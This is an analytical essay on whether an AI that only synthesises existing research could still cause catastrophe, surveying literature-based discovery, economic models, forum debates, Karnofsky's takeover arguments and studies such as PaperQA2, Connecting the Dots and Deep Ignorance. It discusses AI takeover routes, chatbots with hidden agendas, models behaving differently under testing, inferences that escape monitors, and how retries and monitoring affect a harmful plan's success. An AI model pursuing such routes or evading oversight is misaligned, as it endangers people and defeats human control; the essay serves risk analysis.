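# Is an AI that can synthesise research but not do original research still an alignment risk?

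## What research synthesis is, and how it could bear on risk

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Much of its literature concerns what a capable system might do if that effort fails. One dispute is whether an AI system could still cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions if it can find, combine and apply almost everything people already know but cannot make discoveries of its own.

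Some researchers think an AI that can synthesise research but not do original research is not an alignment risk, because they expect that overpowering human defences would require new ideas. Others reply that existing knowledge, combined quickly and applied at scale, is dangerous enough. The two sides often mean different things by "original", so the word needs a definition first.

### From looking up a fact to forming a concept

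Intellectual work runs along a scale. The simplest kind is retrieving a fact, such as the oven temperature for a white loaf. Summarising a field is harder, such as reading forty articles on sourdough and writing a page on what bakers agree about. A baker who uses the standard ratio of flour to water to turn a recipe for two loaves into one for a school canteen is applying a known method to a new case. Joining findings that nobody has joined is further up the scale. For example, someone who reads in a water company's notice that the disinfectant has changed, and in a baking manual that the new one slows wild yeast, can guess why the sourdough in town has stopped rising. The hardest kind is forming a new concept, such as the idea that dough rises because something in it is alive and feeding, in an age when nobody thinks of yeast as a living thing.

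Research synthesis means finding, combining and applying knowledge that people have already produced. It covers everything short of a new concept, including connections between fields that nobody has written down. Novel research produces knowledge that nobody could get by applying known methods to known facts in an expected way. Its strongest form is conceptual novelty, an idea or framework that even experts must work to learn.

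RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research institute, cites the usual examples of conceptual novelty, Darwin's natural selection and Einstein's account of gravity as curved spacetime. It offers a rough test for this kind of novelty, which is whether a listener can understand the idea and build on it once someone explains it in words. Chaining several well-known facts into a correct new one is less difficult. Finding a result that matters is harder, and researchers judge what matters partly by taste and fashion, which is one reason RAND expects the argument over "novel" to drag on.

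### Swanson's fish oil

The line between synthesis and original research is hardest to draw when someone combines findings that nobody has combined before. The standard example is from 1986, when Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold triggers spasms that cut blood flow to the fingers. He had run no experiment. According to *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996), one body of medical articles reported that a fatty acid in fish oil can make blood less viscous, and a separate body reported abnormally viscous blood in Raynaud's patients. If A (fish oil) affects B (viscosity), and B matters in C (the disease), then A might affect C.

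Anyone who read both literatures could have drawn that inference, but apparently nobody had done so in print. Swanson checked for this by looking at citations. If neither group of articles cites the other, and no outside article cites the two together, then scientists have probably not considered them side by side. He called the unnoticed connection between them "undiscovered public knowledge". The claim covers only the printed record because, as Swanson and Smalheiser concede, someone may have thought of the connection privately.

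Swanson's guess about fish oil held up fairly well. In a 1989 letter, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, he cited a trial of 32 Raynaud's patients at Albany Medical College as support. The fuller account of the trial, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), reports more qualified results. The doctors gave each patient twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or an olive oil placebo, then cooled the patients' fingers. In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack rose from about 31 minutes to about 47 after six weeks. Among patients with the primary form of the condition, which has no other illness behind it, the doctors could no longer bring on an attack in five of eleven on fish oil, against one of nine on olive oil. These groups are small, and the difference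 is right at the conventional limit of statistical significance (p = 0.05). The doctors found no such benefit in the secondary form. They also gave a physiological reason for trying fish oil, so they may have reached the idea without Swanson's help.

Swanson's hypothesis counts as synthesis, because every fact in the argument was public, the reasoning was a two-step chain, and synthesis as defined above includes unwritten connections. Yet it was a testable medical hypothesis that the literature did not contain, which is what many people mean by a discovery. The definition of novel research also depends on the word "expected", and a pairing that surprises a librarian may not surprise a specialist in blood vessels. Anyone who claims that an AI system "cannot do original research" should therefore say whether it could have done what Swanson did, since a system that could is much more capable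 than one that only summarises.

By 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser had seven examples, so fish oil was not a lucky one-off. The best-supported example linked magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven indirect connections, and more than twelve research groups later reported either a deficiency in migraine patients or a good response to supplements. Swanson had no medical training. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes him as a mathematician and information scientist, and lists viruses as weapons among the subjects he later applied the method to.

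Swanson and Smalheiser thought the real explosion in science was in unnoticed connections. A thousand specialties form about half a million pairs, and ten thousand form about fifty million, which is too many for anyone to read across. Their software, Arrowsmith, helped by listing the words that article titles in two literatures shared and removing some 5,000 uninformative ones. A human expert still had to recognise which of the remaining links were meaningful.

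That sorting takes most of the effort. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a later attempt to rank everything indirectly linked to Raynaud's disease by the number of shared connections. Fish oil came 1,025th, while magnesium came 166th in the list for migraine. Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues write in an essay for the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, that hypotheses further from current knowledge are more surprising but, other things being equal, less likely to be true. They count roughly 25 published hypotheses from the main groups in the field, of which researchers have tested and confirmed only some.

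An AI system trained on both literatures removes the obstacle Swanson started from, which was that no one person reads both. It may also be better than a word list at picking the promising link. But the fish-oil argument was only a suggestion until somebody tested it by cooling patients' fingers, and Swanson and Smalheiser say they aimed to draw attention to a link, not to prove it. A harmful plan built from connections nobody has written down would also include some guesses, and the planner would need a way to test them or enough attempts to succeed despite failures.

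### Gans's line of questions

*A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025), an economics working paper that has not been peer reviewed, offers a more formal model. It treats every possible question as a point on a line, and each question has one true answer. The answers follow a Brownian motion (a continuous random walk), so neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. Knowledge is the set of points whose answers somebody has already found.

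When a question lies between two known points a distance X apart, the uncertainty about its answer, measured as a variance, is d(X − d)/X, where d is the distance to one of the points. The variance is zero at either point and highest halfway between them. Gans's example is a drug whose effects are known at 10 mg and 50 mg. With distance in milligrams, the variance at 30 mg is 20 × 20 / 40 = 10. At 100 mg, there is no known dose above it, so the variance is the full distance from the 50 mg dose, which is 50. Working out the effect at 30 mg "deepens" knowledge, while working it out at 100 mg "expands" it.

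People act on this knowledge only when the variance is at or below some tolerance q, and their payoff is 1 minus the variance divided by q. If q is 8, a doctor would prescribe 15 mg, where the variance is about 4.4 and the payoff about 0.45, but would not risk 30 mg. By assumption, an AI tool gives a perfect answer, worth the full payoff of 1, to any question between two known points no farther apart than its range, and no help anywhere else. With a range of 40 mg, the tool makes every dose from 10 to 50 mg safe to prescribe, though nobody has run a new experiment.

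This is the clearest formal version of the idea that an unoriginal system can still be powerful. The tool never adds to knowledge, but it can greatly increase what people can do with the knowledge they have. Its reach also grows with human research. If its range is only 25 mg, it is useless in a 40 mg gap until someone tests 30 mg and splits the gap into two 20 mg stretches, which it can cover. Gans finds that scientists have reason to make discoveries where the tool can use them, even if this means less ambitious research when the tool is only moderately good.

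The model leaves out a lot, some of which matters for risk. Gans assumes that AI cannot expand knowledge, following critics of language models and what he calls the prevailing view, so the model is not evidence for that claim. The model also simplifies by treating accuracy as all-or-nothing, though Gans argues that smoothing it would not change his main results. His companion paper, *Growth in AI Knowledge* (2025), models a trade-off between the width of the gaps an AI can span and its accuracy. A more recent abstract of the first paper, on Gans's NBER page, adds a tool that helps scientists as well as the people who apply their findings.

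Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease also doesn't fit on a single line. The two were not neighbouring doses with a gap between them, but topics in different fields, joined by a shared middle term. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, describe AI as improving the search through a vast space of combinations, which suits his case better. They split research into stages and find that AI is strong at design and has a subtler effect on the generation of questions. In Gans's model the questions exist before anyone asks them, whereas a new concept often consists in asking something nobody had thought to ask. The newsletter Humane Ingenuity gives the length of Britain's coast as an example, and claims that a language model trained on everything written before 1966 would not have been curious about it, though this is an intuition that nobody has tested.

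### Aims, access and ability

Alignment risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm by pursuing aims or taking actions that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a company might tell a model to cut costs at a waterworks, and the model might switch off the contamination alarms and hide that it did so. Misuse risk is the risk that a person uses a system to cause harm on purpose, for example by getting a model to explain how to contaminate a reservoir.

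*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, makes the same division. It covers weapons under misuse and loss of control in a separate part on malfunctions, according to a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy (*International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the experts disagree widely about loss of control and that some call it implausible.

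The distinction matters because much of the available evidence is about misuse. An experiment that tests whether a novice gets further with a chatbot than without one measures how much the chatbot's knowledge helps a person who already has a motive and does the physical work. The same knowledge would become an alignment risk only if the system made the attempt itself and had some way to carry it out.

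It helps to split risk into three parts. Capability is whether a system could carry out a harmful action if it tried. Propensity is how likely it is to try. Opportunity is whether it has the access, the time and the lack of supervision that the action requires. A locksmith can open your front door, has no wish to rob you, and is at home asleep. For any particular harm that a system might attempt, the parts combine as

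P(harm) = P(opportunity) × P(attempt, given opportunity) × P(success, given both).

If any term is near zero, so is the product. Synthesis bears mainly on the last term, success. Nothing about reading all of chemistry suggests that a system would become more inclined to poison anyone. The terms are not fully independent, though. Companies give useful systems more access, and a system that is good at synthesis is very useful, so capability tends to increase opportunity. According to Inside Privacy's summary, greater autonomy also makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does damage. Propensity is hard to measure because some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to the review's press release, which the Australian news agency AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

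### Two claims, and two sizes of harm

We need evidence to assess two competing claims about what an AI must be able to do to cause a catastrophe. One is that originality is necessary, so a system that can only synthesise research will always fall short. The other is that synthesis is sufficient, so a system that does it well enough has all the ability it needs. The claims cannot both be true, but both could be false, because a catastrophe might need no new ideas but still need laboratory skill, money or the trust of many people.

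The two claims also call for different evidence. A single workable route to catastrophe through existing knowledge would refute the necessity claim, and writers on alignment forums dispute whether one exists when they argue over whether an AI takeover would need new ideas. The sufficiency claim holds only if the system can complete every step of such a route. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes a related distinction in its safety thresholds, where CB-1 concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones.

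"Catastrophe" covers two sizes of harm. One is mass harm, in which very many people die or a society's basic systems fail, and the survivors rebuild. The other is human extinction, or a loss of control over AI systems that people can never reverse. ASIS International's account of the review mentions that regaining control can be expensive or even impossible. Mass harm has happened without any new science, since known diseases have killed tens of millions of people. Human extinction has no precedent, and a permanent loss of control would have to withstand everything people tried in order to undo it, including responses that no existing text describes. Someone can therefore consistently believe that a system limited to synthesis could kill a great many people but could not kill or permanently subdue everyone else. Many people who seem to disagree about originality may be thinking of different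 disasters.

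## Theoretical arguments on whether catastrophe requires new ideas

Arguments that only an AI capable of original work could be dangerous often start from what existing systems have failed to do. In *My model of what is going on with LLMs* (2025), the theoretical computer scientist Cole Wyeth wrote that large language models had "never done anything important". He said they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about, written nothing that anyone would want to read a year later, and made no new connection in any science, although they had memorised more than any person could. He called this a crux of his view.

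Wyeth's standard was lower than conceptual novelty, and Swanson's fish-oil argument would probably have met it. He inferred from the models' failure that intelligence is a set of distinct abilities, so a system can have a lot of one and none of another. He suspected that the models could not learn efficiently from little material, keep learning between conversations, or plan coherently over long periods.

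Wyeth's conclusion was mainly about timing. He argued that finding the missing abilities would take new insights and probably decades, and that human-level AI would not arrive before then. He did not argue that a model without original insight would be harmless. The benefit for safety was extra time, and when a commenter called AnthonyC hoped that people might be ready for human-level AI if it were decades away, Wyeth agreed. AnthonyC also pointed out that almost no human has passed the test either. Wyeth replied that the failure is more surprising in a system that knows far more than any human, and that the models could not yet manage a project that takes an average employee a week or a month. AnthonyC's objection is stronger against a claim about danger than against one about timing, since people have started wars and carried out massacres without discovering anything.

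The alignment researcher Abram Demski asked other readers for counterexamples and supplied one he had heard second-hand. A chemist was stuck on one step of a synthesis, and a language model gave a plausible explanation of the problem and suggested a change that worked. The chemist assumed that the model had read the idea somewhere, but could not find a source even after learning what to look for. Demski drew only a weak conclusion from the story, and the discussion that followed showed how hard the test is to apply. Wyeth said that proving any open conjecture would count, provided nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose, but also that his standard was the production of conceptual knowledge. These two standards can give different answers, because a proof assembled from known techniques can settle a conjecture without adding a concept. Another participant noted that if people credit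 every joint insight to the human partner, a model's first insight of its own will look like a sudden leap, even if the model had contributed much to the earlier ones.

Wyeth attributed the failure to the way developers train language models, which is to predict the next token (a word or part of one). He thought this left almost no room for deliberation across many words. A commenter called hmys answered that what a model computes at one word remains available when it processes later words, so training also rewards computations that help it predict words much further on. Wyeth conceded that this undid an important part of his explanation. But unless a model writes its thoughts down, its number of layers limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence. Wyeth still doubted that having models write out long chains of reasoning would overcome this limit.

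By late 2025 he had abandoned that doubt, having decided that he had underestimated models that reason in writing before they answer, and that developers could reliably make models more capable by spending more money. He had also made a bet on the pace of progress with Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly. He conceded the bet in early 2026, after the research organisation METR estimated the "time horizon" of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. He now thought very short timelines more likely than not and his 2025 predictions probably wrong, though he said METR's estimate was not his main reason.

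When he began to back away from his view, he still had not seen a very convincing original insight from a language model, and he wondered whether he was changing his mind too early. Models had become much better at long tasks while their originality remained in doubt, which is a problem for anyone who uses originality as the warning sign.

### The limits of checkable work

By September 2026, sceptics on the alignment forums were defending a narrower position. They accepted that current methods could produce systems far better than any person at hacking and routine research, but doubted that such systems could take over.

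Sceptics base their argument on how models improve. Larger models are better at nearly everything, but developers cannot increase model size much faster than they already do. Training examples written by experts also help, but only as fast as experts can write them. The remaining method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt. A model can go far past human ability this way, because no person has to judge the answers. But the method needs a quick automatic check, which exists for a computer break-in or a formal proof but not for a five-year political strategy. Sceptics therefore expect the gains to stay mostly within the kind of task that the model practised.

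Automating AI research would not by itself remove this limit. A model that excels at improving models in the current ways would bring developers to the end point of current methods sooner. If AI at that end point still cannot take over, getting there early makes no difference. The worst these sceptics expect from hacking is a global disaster that humanity survives. They accept that they could be wrong if a model starts to produce new concepts in mathematics or AI research and so invents a better kind of AI. They think this unlikely because, on their reading of a disputed record, AI systems have produced very large results in mathematics before producing even a small new concept.

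Even if all of this is true, developers could move beyond current methods, and AI systems that cannot take over could help them build a system capable of it. Far more people work on AI now than when researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and they have capable AI assistants. They also have good commercial reasons to give models lasting memory and the ability to learn on the job.

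*LLMs and computation complexity* similarly argues that dominating the world would require solving very hard problems, such as predicting markets, designing nanotechnology and steering the interactions of many political and economic agents. According to the essay, a language model cannot do enough computation to solve these directly, even if it is made larger or shows its work. The essay makes an exception for a model that becomes good at coding. That exception is now broad, because a model that can write and run a program is no longer limited to the computation it does while producing text. Solving a very hard problem also doesn't always require new ideas, since a large enough computer can solve some of them with a textbook method.

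### Whether takeover needs a new concept

None of this yet shows that a takeover or human extinction would need new concepts. Someone could accept that language models never form a new concept and still expect them to kill everyone using existing ones. Critics of the September argument pointed out that nobody had argued that new concepts would be necessary. Some of them still leaned towards the sceptics' conclusion, though they didn't find it obvious. One critic thought that extinction would probably need novel research but that lesser catastrophes would not.

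One way to fill the gap is to claim that nearly all intellectual work is conceptually novel. On this view, inventing a technology, persuading people better than any human can, and well over 90% of a thoughtful person's desk work all require new concepts. Something as difficult as taking over the world would then certainly require them too.

This argument proves too much. If nine-tenths of ordinary intellectual work needs new concepts, then language models must already be forming them, because they now do a good deal of that work, and their supposed lack of originality is no comfort. If only ideas like Darwin's and Einstein's count as new concepts, most intellectual work doesn't need them. An engineer who designs a bridge for an awkward river has to think hard, but other engineers can follow the drawings the same afternoon using concepts they already have. The claim about technology is more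 plausible, since some inventions do depend on new concepts, but someone would still have to show that killing or subduing everyone requires such an invention.

GPT-4o, a chatbot that OpenAI released in 2024, is a partial counterexample to the claim that catastrophic persuasion would require new ideas. People around the world formed strong relationships with it, and it changed what some of them wanted. A developer would need no conceptual advance to train a similar model with a hidden agenda, which stayed friendly and occasionally hinted that its users should do something. A model could also acquire such an agenda by accident. If enough people already trusted the model, it might not need to out-argue anyone. But people who are attached to a model may not obey it, and people can learn to resist a form of influence once they have seen it work on others. Trials of AI persuasion are better at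 measuring whether people change their minds or behaviour than at measuring what happens once the public recognises the influence.

Language models also contain almost every concept that people had written down by the time their training ended, so the obstacle that Swanson worked around hardly applies to them. The more existing concepts a system has, the less an inability to form new ones limits it, provided it can find the right concept when it needs it.

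People, each with one body and one mind, have seized power many times using familiar methods, such as making alliances, buying loyalty and arresting rivals before they could organise. In *AI 2027*, the AI systems likewise gain control largely through politics. The historical cases are good evidence that gaining political power does not require a scientific discovery, but weaker evidence about taking over the whole world. Past conquerors and dictators ruled countries and empires, faced opposition from other states, and eventually died. A permanent global takeover would have no successful precedent to copy, so some part of the plan might have to be new even if each tactic were familiar.

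### Small steps and factories

A big result can also come from many small ideas. An AI research programme might slightly improve how efficiently models learn, then how they use long documents, with no single advance as important as the transformer. Together, these improvements could produce a system better than people at everything. If so, routine and conceptual progress differ partly in speed. Human researchers also reach new concepts through many half-formed ideas, most of which they discard. A sceptic can reply that the number of attempts matters. A program that writes proofs at random will eventually prove any provable theorem, but it could take far too long to be useful.

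The same disagreement arises over industry. Suppose AI systems control robots that can build more robots and factories. Those who expect rapid growth argue that labour is the main bottleneck, and that copying existing factories with unlimited labour could double the economy every year for a decade or more. Their opponents answer that industry on that scale would exhaust the materials and sites that present methods can use. Ten annual doublings would multiply output by 1,024. A steel industry a thousand times larger is unlikely to get its ore and power in the same way as today's, so engineers would have to develop new methods faster than human industry ever has.

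Whether those methods count as conceptually new is unclear. Finding another source of a metal is often expensive, but the result is easy to check, so a large robot workforce could try many options. The answer also depends on whether people cooperate. The builders can follow familiar designs and wait for permits if humans welcome the factories, but if humans are bombing the factories, the builders have to get round obstacles that their opponents keep changing. Some people who expect rapid growth concede that new ideas would matter more in that case.

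### Control over machinery

How much originality an AI needs to take over depends heavily on what it controls at the start. An AI on a computer with no network connection would need an extraordinary new method to kill everyone within a day. An AI with unsupervised control of many countries' weapons, factories, laboratories and construction robots could kill billions of people with existing methods and keep its hardware running afterwards. Real systems are between these extremes, and they move closer to the second each time people give them more control.

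The strongest objection to the idea that originality is necessary is that how much originality an AI would need depends on human decisions as well as on the system. A model could become more dangerous without gaining any ability, as armies and companies connect more equipment to it. The United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both are interested in automating other military decisions. Robots that can maintain a data centre would remove another reason for an AI to keep people alive.

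Sceptics accept much of this but reply that human extinction would require two conditions. AI systems must control enough machinery, which the sceptics think would take at least five more years with current methods. The many systems must also work together towards the same outcome. If they controlled the machinery but did not coordinate, the result would be a global disaster, after which the survivors would probably destroy every AI they could find. The more machinery the systems control, and the more warfare favours the attacker, the less coordination they need.

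### Strategy as the missing skill

Defenders of the September argument think language models lack practised competence at long-term strategy and the ability to notice when they have drifted from a goal and return to it. They do not insist that human extinction requires true creativity, so the argument depends less on new concepts than it first appears to. Models may gain some of these skills from simulated games and long practice tasks. But success in politics takes years to show and is hard to score automatically, and training on checkable tasks may even damage the judgement that politics requires.

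Sceptics think a friendly chatbot with a hidden agenda could easily get thousands of users to do small favours, but would find it much harder to arrange those favours so that they add up to control of a country without any user, journalist or police force working out what is happening. They expect such a scheme to peak as an enormous cult that governments discover and suppress.

There is some evidence that models can learn to keep pursuing a goal through a long task. OpenAI's reported work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, involved coordinating thousands of agents on one long problem. Newer models have also got further in the computer game Pokémon, which tests whether they can remember a goal over a long period. Neither task is much like politics. In mathematics, a formal check can reject a faulty proof, and Pokémon preserves progress and presents every player with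 the same sequence of challenges. A plan for taking power has to change when opponents change their plans, and there is no clear measure of its progress.

Strategy may itself require originality. To judge an unfamiliar plan, people seem to build a detailed picture of how the world would respond, and this may draw on the same ability as forming a new concept. If it does, a system that lacks originality will also be bad at strategy, and the sceptics are right. If strategy is a separate skill that improves with practice, a system could acquire it without having an original idea. Nobody has settled this question, which matters more for the risk of takeover than whether a model can produce a new theory in physics.

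### Karnofsky's two routes

Two older arguments by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, also differ on whether the AI must be capable of original research. One concerns what he calls PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"), an AI system that could do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Its copies would find ways to use computing power more efficiently, allowing developers to run more copies that would do more research. The danger comes from discoveries that people cannot keep up with, so a system limited to synthesis would pose little danger of this kind.

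In his essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities would still be dangerous if there were enough of them. A modest amount of property that nobody can shut down might house a huge population of them. They could make money by trading and break into computers around the world. They could also use deception, threats or an honest promise of better treatment after the takeover to win human allies, who could rent servers and buy buildings in their own names.

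| | Automated science (PASTA) | Sheer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ability assumed | Can do all the work of advancing science | Roughly human |
| Source of power | Discoveries and new technology | A huge population acting together |
| If the systems cannot make discoveries | The argument fails | Much of it survives |
| Main practical obstacle | Experiments and manufacturing take years | Recruiting people and staying hidden |

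The argument from numbers assumes some capacity for new ideas. Karnofsky includes research on advanced weapons among the population's activities, and a system with human abilities would presumably share human originality. Applying the argument to a synthesis-only system means removing both the weapons research and the originality. The population would still be formidable without them, because most members of an army or a civil service never make a discovery and the organisation does not need them to.

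Critics think the arguments for both routes are too hasty. On automated science, they point out that the number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years without an obvious acceleration in progress. Scientists often reach the same breakthrough independently at about the same time, which suggests that breakthroughs depend on the right groundwork and that adding more thinkers would not bring them much sooner. Defenders reply that in many industries costs fall predictably as investment grows, and that AI systems could lay the groundwork faster because they would think and communicate faster than people.

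Manufacturing is harder to speed up by thinking. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten to build and fit out. A new weapon also needs materials, precise equipment and rounds of testing, and an AI would have reason to make sure it worked the first time. These delays count most against the scientific route, but an AI building its own conventional army would face them too. An AI that took over existing weapons would avoid most of them, so access is again the important variable.

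The argument from numbers relies more on the AI's ability to manage people. Napoleon and Genghis Khan won followers partly through personal presence and victories, and an AI speaking through a screen has neither. A human front man could supply the presence, but then the AI would depend on him. Governments can freeze its bank accounts and could blockade any territory it held. Overcoming these obstacles wouldn't require a scientific breakthrough, but the plan could fail at any of them.

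### An illustrative calculation

A simple model helps to separate and compare the effects of one missing idea and many chances of ordinary failure. All its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a plan has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others. Of these, k steps need a new idea. If the system completes a routine step with probability p and a novel step with probability q, the chance that the whole plan succeeds is

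p^(n−k) × q^k.

The table applies this to a plan of 20 steps.

| Novel steps | Routine steps succeed | Novel step succeeds | Attempts allowed | Whole plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | – | 1 per step | 36% |
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 1 per step | 2% |
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 50 at the novel step | 35% |
| 1 | 95% | 0.1% | 50 at the novel step | 2% |
| 0 | 80% | – | 1 per step | 1% |
| 0 | 80% | – | 2 per step | 44% |

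If a plan depends on one novel step that works 5% of the time, and the system gets only one attempt at it, the plan has at most a 5% chance of success, however good the system is at everything else. With 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, and the plan is almost as likely to succeed as if the step had been routine. A system that needs no new ideas but fails one routine step in five would complete a 20-step plan only about 1% of the time. A second try at every step would raise that to 44%.

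Small differences in reliability matter even more in longer plans. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* attributes much of the improvement between generations of models to such differences, using the example of a process with 1,000 steps. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the whole process succeeds about 37% of the time, compared with about 90% if each step succeeds 99.99% of the time. Making a model slightly more reliable could therefore make it much more capable of carrying out a long harmful plan, without making it more original.

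Retries help only if the system can tell, without much effort or risk, that an attempt has failed. Software often meets this condition. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes models as strong at very large software engineering ("SWE") jobs that are easy to check and need little novel thinking. It forecasts that by the end of 2026 models will succeed half the time at some such jobs that would take a person years or even decades. Much of hacking is similar, because an intruder soon learns whether a break-in has worked. Bribing a general is harder to retry, because the general may lie in response, or refuse and call the police.

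If each failed attempt at the novel step carries a 10% chance that someone notices and stops the plan, the 35% in the table falls to about 13%. At a 50% chance, it falls to about 4%, which removes most of the benefit of retrying. Monitoring can therefore reduce the danger even when people cannot make the system less capable, as long as they catch its failures and respond.

Assuming independence overstates the planner's chances in some places. A system with poor judgement may fail at many steps for the same reason, and fifty attempts at a new idea may all repeat the same mistake. Sceptics would also say that 5% is much too high for a step that needs a new concept. At 0.1%, fifty attempts give the plan only a 2% chance of success, and if the system cannot form the concept, no number of attempts will help. But originality is necessary only if every workable plan contains such a step, and a system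 with enough access may be able to choose a plan that does not.

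## Controlled tests of synthesis and originality in AI models

If an AI system can be good at synthesis and bad at original research, tests of the two abilities should give different results. Synthesis is easier to test because an examiner can look up the answers. Original research has no known answers to check against, so researchers mostly ask experts to rate a model's ideas. Those ratings can change a good deal once somebody tries the ideas.

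### Finding what the literature contains

In 2024 FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, compared human experts with PaperQA2, a program that used language models to search scientific papers. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings. Each answer appeared in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature. PaperQA2 searched by keyword, summarised the promising passages, scored their relevance, followed citations to related papers, and searched again if it had found too little.

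The nine experts had, or were studying for, a doctorate in biology or a related science. They had about a week, could use any online tool, and earned more if they did well. When PaperQA2 chose an answer, it was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the experts. Over all the questions, it got 66.0% right and they got 67.7%, which is no real difference. PaperQA2 was more accurate on the questions it answered because it declined to answer about 22% of the full set, while the experts' averages imply that they declined only about 8%.

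PaperQA2 also wrote articles on 240 human genes. Each took about eight minutes and cost about $4.50. Graders who did not know the source of each statement compared a sample with Wikipedia's articles on the same genes. In PaperQA2's articles, 13.5% of statements had a citation that did not support them, compared with 24.9% in Wikipedia's. Volunteers write Wikipedia, though, and it is easier to beat than a specialist's review.

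The task closest to Swanson's method was finding contradictions. The program took the claims in 93 biology papers and searched the rest of the literature for findings that conflicted with them. It reported an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper, and experts agreed with 70% of them. Someone relying on the list would therefore follow a false lead nearly a third of the time, but would also learn of many conflicts that few people have time to look for.

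"Superhuman synthesis" is a generous description of these results, because a question whose answer sits in one passage tests search more than the ability to combine findings. The team also used the questions to design PaperQA2, although the program did about as well on 101 new questions written later. But the models inside PaperQA2 are now several generations old, so current systems can do at least this well.

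### A city known only by its distances

A model can also join facts during training. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could work out a fact that no document in its training data stated. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos each a meaningless label, such as "City 50337". Then they wrote 25,225 training examples, each giving the distance or direction between a labelled city and a known one. One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km.

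A single distance gives very little information, since every place on a circle is 16,900 km from Sydney. A second distance usually narrows the location to the two points where the circles cross, and a third can show which is correct. The researchers made this harder by adding small errors to the distances. They also used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model could not guess from nearby ones.

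The researchers gave GPT-3.5 further training on these examples and then asked it what City 50337 was. The prompt contained no distances, and the model could not write out any reasoning before it answered. On average, it named the correct city 56% of the time. It could also use what it had inferred. When the researchers offered it dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave a probability of 57% to the dish from the city's own country, which it had to work out first.

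When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt, again allowing no written reasoning, the model failed. The model trained on the examples had therefore probably identified the city during training, rather than recalling distances and calculating from them when asked. In another task, each training example reported a single coin flip. The researchers could usually tell from a model's answers whether it had trained on a coin that landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Distinguishing the two with confidence takes more than a hundred flips.

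These results suggest that deleting the sentences that state a dangerous conclusion may not stop a model from reaching it. The training examples never included the sentence "City 50337 is Paris", so deleting that sentence could not have hidden the city's identity. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that hints about a hazardous fact might similarly remain in descriptions of standard laboratory methods. This kind of inference also leaves no written trace, so people who monitor a model's output might not notice what it has worked out. That makes it relevant to alignment risk as well as to misuse.

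However, the conditions were very favourable. The model saw about 5,000 examples for each city, all on the same narrow subject, whereas real hints would be scattered among millions of irrelevant documents. On the harder tasks its answers were unreliable, and Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in dangerous cases. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, which suggests that the ability grows with scale, but two models are too few to be sure.

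GPT-3.5 also knew a lot about Paris before the experiment began, so it had to attach a new label to a place it already knew. A model drawing a dangerous conclusion that nobody has drawn before would have no existing concept to attach it to. The experiment is therefore good evidence of synthesis but provides little evidence about forming new concepts.

### Removing a whole subject

If a model can rebuild a missing fact from hints, a developer could try removing the hints too. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that might help someone make a weapon. They compiled a list of key terms from papers on the subject. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version sent some of these documents to a second program, which kept the harmless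 ones. The team then trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered text.

The filtering effectively limited what the models remembered. The filtered models scored at about chance on questions about the missing subject when they could not compare the possible answers. Their general knowledge and common sense did not suffer. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

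The filter did not stop models from using hazardous information in a prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model on the filtered-out subject and gave it the abstract.

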